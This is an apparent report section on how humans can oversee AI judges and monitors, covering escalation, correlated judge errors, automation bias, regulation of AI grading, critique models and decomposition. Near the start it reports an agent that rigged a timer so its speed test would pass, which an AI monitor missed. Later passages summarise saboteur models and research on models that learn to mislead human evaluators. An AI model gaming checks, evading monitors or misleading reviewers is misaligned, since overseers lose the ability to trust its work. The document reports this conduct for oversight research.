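Escalation sends people the cases where the judge is unsure, so they never see its confident mistakes. In one MALT transcript, an agent was asked to make code run faster, but instead it altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had improved the code without "mocking timers". A reviewer who started with the highest scores would reach this transcript last. Lowering the threshold would not have helped much either, because METR's monitors seldom gave intermediate scores.

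METR expects better prompts and more capable monitors to reduce such failures, and results from 2026 suggest they have for reward hacking. But any system that escalates by confidence lets some of these errors through by design. If Jung and colleagues' procedure let 55,700 of 100,000 verdicts stand with a 10 per cent error limit, up to 5,570 of them could be wrong without anyone seeing them.

The remedy is to send people a random sample of the confident verdicts as well. This works when errors are common. If 10 per cent of the accepted verdicts are wrong, a sample of 500 will contain about 50 errors, enough to estimate the rate and look for a pattern. It works much less well for rare misbehaviour. In the monitoring example, 200 bad transcripts are among the 94,250 that the monitor did not flag. Someone who reads 500 of the unflagged transcripts at random will find one bad transcript on average,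 and none about a third of the time.

Reviewers can also use a judge's scores without relying on its conclusions. In an experiment by Anthropic, an automated auditor working alone identified only one of three saboteur models. A person then read some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour and found the evidence needed to catch the other two. Three models are too few to estimate a success rate, but the case suggests giving reviewers a ranked list and the original transcripts, not just the auditor's report.

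### More judges

A second AI monitor could reduce the review load by checking the first one's flags. Suppose it has the same error rates, and people see only those of the 5,750 flags that it confirms. If the two monitors err independently, about 640 true flags and 250 false ones remain, so most of the flags people review are true. If the second monitor instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 2,475 false flags remain.

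How much a panel of judges improves on a single judge also depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses 20 per cent of bad transcripts. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses 10.4 per cent. If half of each judge's misses are on transcripts that every judge misses, and the rest are independent, a majority vote misses about 13 per cent. Adding more such judges could never bring that below 10 per cent.

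In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how far models' errors overlap. Their measure works like Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracy. It also distinguishes between two models that give the same wrong answer and two that give different wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade other models' answers without a reference answer. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 against 41 per cent). The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar errors. These models date from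 2024 or earlier, so the trend may have changed. If it has continued, a panel of today's best models offers less protection against errors than its size suggests.

Picking judges from different developers helps somewhat. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites earlier research in which a varied panel of smaller models did better than one large judge, at up to a seventh of the cost. But *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a small study of judges' biases, found no clear case in which a larger pool was more consistent than a single judge.

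Disagreement among a panel of judges can also determine which cases go to a person. When four models from different developers judged 300 conversations for *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), each pair disagreed on 10 to 22 per cent of them, mostly ones in which the tested model's position was ambiguous. Those are sensible cases to send to a person. But if all four judges make the same error, there is no disagreement to trigger a review.

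A panel doesn't have to use majority voting. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, a study from the National University of Singapore, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and then judge one another's feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. The researchers compared several ways of estimating each model's share of valid feedback:

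| Method | Largest error across the six models |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Minority veto (any 4 of 14 can reject), after the same repairs | 2.8 points |
| Regression on human labels | 1.2 points |

Majority voting did badly at first because about 10 per cent of the verdicts were missing or unusable, and the rule effectively counted each of these as a vote to reject. The veto didn't have this problem.

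The veto's estimate of the share of valid feedback had only a small error, but it missed most of the invalid feedback. It accepted 95.5 per cent of valid items and rejected 30.9 per cent of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 items with 75 invalid, roughly the proportion in the study, it would reject 23 invalid items and 42 valid ones. The estimated share of valid feedback would be 93.5 per cent, close to the true 92.5, because most of the errors cancel out. But 52 invalid items would still reach students, and someone who checked the 65 rejections would find about two-thirds were mistakes.

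Both of the better methods also rely on human labels. Jain and colleagues needed them to find that four votes was the best threshold for the veto, and the regression uses them to estimate every judge's error rates. Labelling feedback from five of the models took about 200 hours. The regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades, which was far from true in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen.

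### The right to overrule a grade

People who receive an escalated case need the authority to change the verdict. The European Union's AI Act requires this for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking), and disregard, override or reverse their output.

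The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, so Article 14 covers AI that grades students. The Act makes exceptions for systems that play only a minor part in a decision, such as software that compares a teacher's finished grades with that teacher's usual pattern and flags anomalies. The duty was to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

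Article 14 gives the power to overrule to the staff who run the system, not to the student. A separate article requires the school or exam board to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Another allows anyone significantly affected by a decision to ask what part the system played in it. An explanation can help a student decide whether to appeal, but it does not get the work marked again. Article 14 also does not require a person to check every grade, so a school could comply and still leave most of the AI's marks unchecked.

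England, which the Act doesn't cover, has a stricter rule for its main school qualifications, under which an AI system may not be the sole marker of a student's work. Williamson explains this rule in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the exams regulator Ofqual, and considers what people could do if AI were ever the main marker. They could mark every answer a second time, but that would remove much of the saving. If they marked only some answers, or monitored the statistics for signs of trouble, most students' marks would come from the AI alone. Choosing the answers by the AI's confidence has the weakness already described, and Williamson notes that these confidence measures do not necessarily reflect accuracy. Ofqual is more supportive of using AI to check human marking, where a disagreement can send a script to a second person while a human mark remains in place.

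One British provider already uses AI for most of its judgements of school writing. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon describe the system, in which judges repeatedly choose the better of two pieces and software converts the choices into scores. AI makes 90 per cent of the choices and people make the rest, so a person sees every piece twice. The AI judges agree with people 82 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent for two people. They report that most of the large disagreements come from people who pressed the wrong button or were misled by bad handwriting.

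This is the provider's own account, and its figures measure overall agreement, not fairness to each child. Across a whole school, two human choices per piece should reveal an AI judge that is badly wrong. They give much less protection to a pupil whose unusual story the AI misreads, because the AI's choices outnumber the human ones by nine to one. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that AI still struggles with work unlike its training data. To protect that pupil, a large disagreement about a piece would have to trigger a new human judgement that replaces the AI's, rather than count as one more vote.

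Other advice leaves the final decision with the teacher. Queen Mary University of London recommends using AI to help draft feedback, having people decide the mark, and continuing to use conventional software to mark quizzes and other tasks with fixed answers. Experts quoted in *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) also want people to check AI scores against the rubric, partly because the AI lacks information about the student's circumstances.

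Appeals are harder if nobody can explain the original mark, a problem that Tes, a British education magazine, raises about current AI systems. In England, a person reviews a disputed GCSE or A-level mark, but changes it only if the original marker could not reasonably have awarded it. That rule gives weight to a trained examiner's judgement. If exam boards applied it to a mark from an AI, the reviewer would have to defer to the system that the student was challenging. Exam boards could avoid this by having someone mark the work again without seeing the AI's mark.

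## Why human reviewers miss errors

The authority to overrule an AI judge is useful only if the reviewer notices when the judge is wrong. Reviewers may miss an error because they defer to the AI's verdict, have too much to check, lack the necessary expertise, or find the output convincing. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, more time helps an overworked reviewer but not one who lacks the expertise to recognise the error.

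### Deference to the verdict

Automation bias leads people to follow a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems it didn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on both mistakes among people who work with machines.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can make human reviewers much less accurate. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, each with a rating suggested by an AI, and made 12 of the suggestions wrong on purpose. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience helped considerably, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong.

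People may defer to any verdict they see first, whoever gave it. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in the same paper, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. If that holds for grading, showing a reviewer a colleague's verdict is no safer than showing the AI judge's.

Reviewers may also miss errors because they see the AI's assessment before forming their own. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases and showed them an AI's assessment either before or after they had made up their minds. Wrong assessments swayed participants' judgement, particularly when they came first.

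### Correcting a judge's draft

In many evaluation tools, the AI judge scores an output first, and a person then reviews the score and corrects it if they disagree. Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, argues in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* that this leads people to approve the judge's scores, which she calls the "Rubber-Stamp Effect". Reviewers anchor on the judge's score, especially when they are short of time.

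Missed errors do further harm if developers then use the corrected scores to tune or test the judge. Suppose 300 outputs in a batch are bad and the judge passes 100 of them. Reviewers who see its verdicts catch 40 of these mistakes and approve the other 60. Only 240 outputs are now labelled bad. The judge rejected 200 of those, so its specificity appears to be 83 per cent when it is actually 67 per cent.

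Blind labelling avoids the anchoring, but Dietz thinks it wastes people's expertise. Reviewers get no help with the tedious task of turning a long answer and a complex rubric into a single number, and two reviewers may reach different numbers because they read the rubric differently or miss different details. She also cites the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues found. Some highly paid professional assessors do this work well, but she regards them as exceptions.

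She proposes instead that an expert decide which pieces of information matter for each request, and that a language model search the outputs for them. Researchers call these pieces of information "nuggets". For a question about a medicine, a pharmacist might list the maximum dose and two dangerous interactions, and the model would look for those three facts in 500 answers. The expert is never shown a draft verdict to approve.

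This proposal is based on other people's experiments, although Dietz says evaluation with nuggets goes back more than two decades. Like the medical rubrics Farrow and colleagues tested, a list of nuggets can miss errors nobody expected. Someone also still has to check that the model matches the nuggets correctly.

### Volume and effort

Few studies seem to have measured fatigue directly in people who review AI judges. The closest evidence concerns the effort of making a correction. In a randomised experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels suggested by an AI, and those who had to supply a correction for each error they found were less likely to change the suggestions. The experiment had 2,784 participants, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer errors (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Paying annotators for good performance didn't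 improve it, perhaps because they were already trying hard.

Review software often lets a reviewer approve a verdict with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it. A reviewer with a few hundred cases to finish by the evening therefore has a strong reason to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore says that real oversight requires that staff whose employer measures how many cases they process can overrule the system without hurting their careers.

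High volume can also make reviewers ignore a system that is right. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid. In the previous section's monitoring example, about six in seven flags were false, and a reviewer who has dismissed 30 flags in a row may dismiss the 31st without reading it. Reliance on a tool can fall over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research in Kentucky, where judges adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier practice.

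Two AI systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that audit patients' records and escalate some cases to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 was 72.8 per cent accurate and Sonnet 5 was 72.5 per cent accurate. To reach a target of 76 per cent for the whole system, people had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

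### Expertise and the 106 experiments

A reviewer who knows less than the AI judge also can't tell when to overrule it. The best evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

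On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, a little under a quarter of a standard deviation). The AI still helped people, since the combination did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64).

The average hides a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the studies shows both results with the same kind of participants and the same interface:

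| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgement. People were barely better than guessing at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for choosing when to overrule the AI.

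Human-AI combinations lost accuracy on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). Reviewing an AI judge's verdict is a task of this kind. Combinations did better on creative work such as writing (*g* = 0.19), but that gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Whether the AI gave an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference.

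These experiments mostly predate the models that people now use as judges, and their results varied widely. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, the arrangement Dietz criticises. Only three experiments divided the task into parts in advance and gave each part to a person or an AI. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but three are far too few to show that her division of labour works.

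The meta-analysis measures average performance. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if they catch the rare case in which a model has learned to exploit the judge. But if the judge is more accurate than its reviewers, giving them the last word on every case will probably make the verdicts worse.

### Outputs that convince without being right

Reviewers miss some errors because the output includes a convincing argument for them. Training can encourage this when human approval determines the reward, because a model can then get more reward by seeming right as well as by being right.

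In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people evaluate outputs from before and after the training. The 35 people who evaluated answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per answer. The ten who evaluated programs were students with Python experience, and had ten minutes per program. None of them knew which version of the model had produced an output.

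After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators' mistakes increased in all three set-ups:

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
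| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The questions had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, because evaluators used the full three minutes both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Lack of time may explain part of the error rate, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read.

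Later work has cast doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training process had cut most of the passages short. In 86 to 88 per cent of the examples, the model didn't have enough text to work out the answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check whether the answer was right.

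Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. They then cut the passages again but kept the newer model. Accuracy barely improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result seems to have depended on the older model or other details as well. Wen told them that the cuts were deliberate, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument.

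The critique covers only part of the original study. It reran one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. It found shortened prompts in the programming task too, in roughly a third of cases, but didn't retrain that model. It also accepts the general risk, and reports that it has already occurred in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how much a well-run training process misleads people, but better evidence of what can happen when the reward comes from a judge that can't check the facts. That could include an AI judge that grades work without access to the work's sources.

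### Error verifiability

A good justification should help a reader reject a wrong answer as well as accept a right one. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property "error verifiability" and propose a way to measure it. A rater first judges an answer without any justification. The answers then fall into four groups: wrong ones that the rater accepted or rejected, and right ones that the rater accepted or rejected. A rater next judges each answer with the model's justification, and the score is the average accuracy across the four groups:

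*v* = ¼ (accuracy on wrong answers first accepted + wrong answers first rejected + right answers first rejected + right answers first accepted)

Each group has the same weight, however many answers it contains. A reader who believes everything therefore gets 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones, for a score of 0.5, even if the model is right 90 per cent of the time.

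In a small study using competition mathematics problems, 19 undergraduates judged answers correctly 83.6 per cent of the time without a justification and 80.9 per cent of the time with one. Each figure is based on about 150 judgements, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but the results make a large benefit unlikely. AI raters that had to reply without working through the problem improved from 55.0 to 84.8 per cent when given a justification. A justification therefore seems to help mainly when the reader couldn't have judged the answer unaided.

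Zhu and colleagues then used AI raters to compare seven models on five benchmarks. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest verifiability, and the difference was mostly in their wrong answers. Training on preferences had a similar effect in one model, Tulu 3.1. After this training, raters' accuracy with the justification fell from 71.7 to 60.2 per cent on wrong answers to school mathematics problems that they had first accepted. The researchers think this training makes every answer more fluent and so removes signs that would have alerted a reader.

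Question difficulty could also explain the results of the comparison between models. A strong model gets only the harder questions wrong, and errors on those are harder to spot whatever the justification looks like. Sorting answers by the rater's first verdict controls for this only roughly. The AI raters also agreed only moderately with the students (kappa about 0.5). Still, nothing in the results suggests that justifications become more useful to reviewers as models improve.

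Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style didn't reliably help, and neither did making the model sound less certain when its confidence was low. The methods that worked added information. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with other attempts at the same problem and marked where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, marking the claims that a stronger model had found to be false or uncheckable raised it by 0.03 to 0.09.

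A study of political persuasion suggests that the amount a model writes also matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect on people's opinions better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a persuader had made things up was almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it was no more persuasive than trained debaters.

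Hackenburg and colleagues list people who audit AI systems among the possible targets of such persuasion, but they didn't test auditors. Their participants discussed policy questions with no agreed correct answer and weren't asked to check the claims. An auditor with access to the sources should do better. The effect on participants' opinions shrank to about a seventh of its original size within five to ten months, but this would help auditors little because they give their verdicts straight after reading.

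### Evidence instead of a verdict

Google DeepMind's research on human-AI complementarity suggests that AI can still help reviewers if the help takes the right form. Bridgers and colleagues had people and an AI rater check 1,918 factual sentences from the Gemini chatbot. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, using the majority verdict as its answer and the size of the majority as its confidence. It was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 80.6 per cent for majority votes of human raters recruited online.

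On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were 71.3 per cent accurate and the AI was 60.5 per cent accurate. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. This fits the meta-analysis, because escalating by confidence selected cases that people judged more accurately than the AI.

The researchers then tested nine kinds of AI assistance on separate groups of raters. Some groups saw only the AI's search results or the quotations it selected as evidence. Others also saw its reasoning, verdict, confidence or some combination of these.

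Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts along with the evidence were 86 per cent accurate when the AI was right, compared with 71.3 per cent for unaided raters. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, and overall they were not significantly more accurate. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were 79.3 per cent accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0 per cent against 61.5 per cent for unaided raters, so the help did not make them less accurate. An AI can draw a misleading verdict from sound quotations, and a rater who sees only the quotations can still reach the right conclusion.

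The combined system reached 91.3 per cent when the human raters were given evidence. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because these raters worked later than the unaided raters they were compared with. In a third round, unaided raters had improved a lot, and combining their verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3 per cent. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help.

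Showing newcomers evidence without a verdict is a good default, but an organisation with experienced reviewers should check that the assistance still helps them. The experiment used single sentences that a web search can often settle. Quotations are less likely to be enough to judge a legal argument or a 40-page report.

### Designs that reduce deference

The simplest change is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the judge's. Agudo and colleagues' experiment supports this, and *Trusting the Tool* cites other research in which recording a verdict first reduced over-reliance. It takes reviewers longer than approving a draft. Zhu and colleagues also interpret the evidence as showing that such measures make people rely on AI less, but not more selectively, so a reviewer may keep a wrong first verdict when the judge is right. Sending cases where the reviewer and the judge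 disagree to a second person who sees neither verdict can limit this.

The DeepMind results suggest that reviewers who need help before they decide should see sources without a conclusion. Explanations are riskier because they can increase over-reliance, although *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the task alone. A reference to the exact page of a contract makes checking that easy, but three paragraphs on why the contract is valid may not.

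Agreeing with the AI should take as much effort as disagreeing. *Bias in the Loop* recommends making an annotator's workload independent of what the AI suggested. Review software could do this by asking for a one-line reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees.

Warnings are easy to give, but they don't reliably stop reviewers from relying too much on an AI. In experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning made participants less likely to adopt an AI's mistakes, but the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task. Bridgers and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the assistant could be wrong, yet those who saw its verdict with its reasoning still relied on it too much.

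*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. Planting such cases in their ordinary workload would also measure how many errors they miss. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Real errors may be harder to spot, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of them.

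## Critiques and smaller questions as help for human judges

Planting errors shows how many a reviewer misses, but only because someone knows where the errors are. Testing any method for judging work that is too hard for the reviewers also requires someone who knows the right answers. Sandwiching, a design that Bowman and colleagues adopted from Ajeya Cotra, therefore uses tasks that are too hard for the participants but not for specialists.

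### Sandwiching

In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking clinicians or reading medical research. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. Clinicians then compare the model's advice with the advice the same model gives under their own careful supervision. If the non-specialists have failed, the researchers change the method and try again. The goal is a method that works the first time, because nobody will be able to check the result once a task is beyond every specialist.

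In the simplified first trial in 2022, ten people answered multiple-choice questions with and without an Anthropic chatbot. Half of them answered exam questions from MMLU. The others had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story from the QuALITY collection.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
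| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the chatbot, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants did better than the chatbot partly by asking it for facts and definitions before asking for the answer, or by putting each option to it in a fresh conversation and looking for contradictions. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could check against the text. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

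The trial left out the hardest part of sandwiching, which is deciding when a method is reliable enough to stop. Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could tell which tactics worked. The researchers also dropped one of the five participants from each group for scoring far above the others without help (84 and 89 per cent), leaving results from only eight people. They were often overconfident. On MMLU, the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99 per cent on 84 of 100 questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong.

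### Critique models

In that trial, people had to think of their own questions. A critique model does part of this work by listing possible flaws in an output, and a person then decides which are real. It can take an hour to find the line of a program that lets an intruder read private files, but only a minute to confirm the problem once someone points it out.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models on human-written critiques. They then asked people to find flaws in summaries of long passages. Those who could see eight critiques from a model found about 50 per cent more flaws than those who saw none.

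A longer list could contain more false complaints, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that only its writer knew. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time with the model's critiques and 27 per cent without them. The summary writers considered 71 per cent of the reviewers' critiques valid when reviewers had help and 73 per cent when they didn't, so the help hardly affected the critiques' quality. Most of the additional flaws reviewers found with help were minor, though, and many were omissions. The instructions also told reviewers to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so the model's critiques might help less when someone reads all of it.

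Saunders and colleagues also found that a model could recognise some answers as flawed but could not explain what was wrong with them. They saw no clear sign that this gap was closing in larger models. A warning without a reason gives a reviewer little help, because they still have to search the whole answer for the flaw.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied critiques of computer code rather than summaries. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then rated several critiques of each altered program, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family.

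CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on a program. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the libraries involved.

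CriticGPT also invented bugs, and raised trivial complaints, much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more of these false alarms. OpenAI could adjust the balance by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + weight × number of passages criticised

A higher weight favours longer lists. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training.

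Contractors also worked in teams with CriticGPT, starting from its draft critique, and could delete, edit or add comments. The teams' critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques but more than those written by people alone. Contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they mainly filtered the model's list.

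CriticGPT was also useful outside code. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless" and sent the ones it criticised to a second person, along with the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the second person agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Second reviewers who worked without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of the "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates the critic's usefulness, because the higher figure seems to cover only answers that it had criticised, and reviewers may have deferred to it.

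Newer models have surpassed both of these critics, and some researchers have since trained critics against a model that tries to fool them. OpenAI assumed, but did not test, that catching more bugs in training data produces a better model. The programs in its experiment were also short, whereas an agent's work can extend over many files.

Even with a better critic, people who read the same critique may make the same mistakes. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a conference paper after reading one AI critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's own reviewers, working independently, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial on one paper can't show that the critique caused the difference, and the more similar ratings might be more accurate. But if the critique did make the ratings more similar, they are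 worth less than four independent opinions.

The procedure in *DeepFact* (2026) reduces this risk. Experts first work alone, labeling claims from AI-written research reports and recording their confidence. They then read an AI checker's verdict and reasons, and change their label if the checker has better evidence. The researchers tell them that both the checker and their own labels contain mistakes, but not how accurate the checker is. The original labels stay on record, so anyone can see how much the checker changed the experts' minds.

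### Critiques of critiques

People who can't judge a critique may still be able to judge a critique of it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 graduates and questions from Chinese exams, 64 per exam, in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. To write a critique, one person compared two other people's answers to a question and gave a verdict. Another person read both answers and two such critiques before giving a verdict.

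| Exam | One person's answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Majority vote of five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% |

Accuracy rose at every step, but a critique of critiques uses the work of five people, so the fair comparison is with five people who answer separately and vote. The critique of critiques beat that vote by 9 points in mathematics and by 1.6 to 5 points in the other exams. In figure reasoning, the lead was a single question. A vote among critiques, with the same total effort, did as well as the critique of critiques in Chinese and almost as well in English.

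The more relevant experiment for AI oversight is the one in which a model wrote the answers and critiques and people gave the final verdict. Wen and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 on mathematics and English questions that the model answered better than the graduates did. People who compared two of the model's answers were 1.6 to 7 points more accurate than the answers were. People who compared two of its critiques were 5 to 9 points more accurate than the critiques in three of the four set-ups and 1.6 points less accurate in the fourth. Adding another level of critique lowered people's accuracy in three of the four set-ups. Many of these differences could be due to chance because the experiment used so few questions. The evidence therefore supports one round of critique better than a long chain.

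Models gained little from criticising their own critiques. When both answers being compared were wrong, Qwen2.5 14B found the right answer only about 1 per cent of the time, and Gemma 2 9B 14 per cent. These are small, old models, and newer ones may do better. But comparing two answers mainly helps when at least one is right, so it offers little protection against a mistake that both answers share.

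### Splitting one judgement into many

Critiques still leave the person to judge the whole output. Decomposition splits the judgement into questions that are small enough for a person to answer. Suppose an AI model has written a 60-page report that recommends replacing a city's diesel buses with electric ones, because this would save £40 million over 15 years. Few people could say whether the report is right, but they could answer many of the questions it depends on:

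| Question | How a person can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the contract give a price of £450,000 per bus? | Read one page |
| Does the total include all 200 buses? | Check one multiplication |
| Do the cited trials show that batteries last 12 years? | Compare the claim with a few passages |
| Do trials in a flat city with mild winters apply to this one? | Weigh the differences |
| If all this is true, does the saving follow? | Combine the answers |

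Researchers already check facts in long answers this way. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the authors independently checked 300 claims from models' answers. For each claim, they saw the sentence it came from and up to ten search results, but not the automatic label. They could answer that the evidence was inconclusive instead of guessing. Relevance was a separate question, because a report can be full of true statements that have nothing to do with its conclusion.

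Someone also has to decide how each answer affects the overall verdict. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, requires its AI judge to keep a report's previous score after checking a narrow question, unless the new evidence changes a fact behind that score and the change matters under the rubric. A wrong bus price would lower the report's score if the saving depended on it, but a wrong date in a footnote probably wouldn't.

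Two proposals from 2018 use decomposition to train models. In iterated amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, a person breaks the question about the buses into smaller ones, gives them to copies of a model, and uses the answers to reach a verdict. Developers then train the model to produce that verdict directly. The improved model can answer bigger subquestions, so a person with several copies of it can judge a harder report, and the cycle repeats.

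Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Jan Leike and colleagues, trains models to help with evaluation. People might train one model to find the relevant passage in a source and another to spot spreadsheet errors, because they can check both kinds of work. They then mark whole reports with the help of these models and use the marks to train a model that writes reports. That model could later help people evaluate something harder, such as a transport plan for an entire region. McAleese and colleagues describe critiques as only the first step of this process. They did not know when to add another step, or whether critiques would work for that step.

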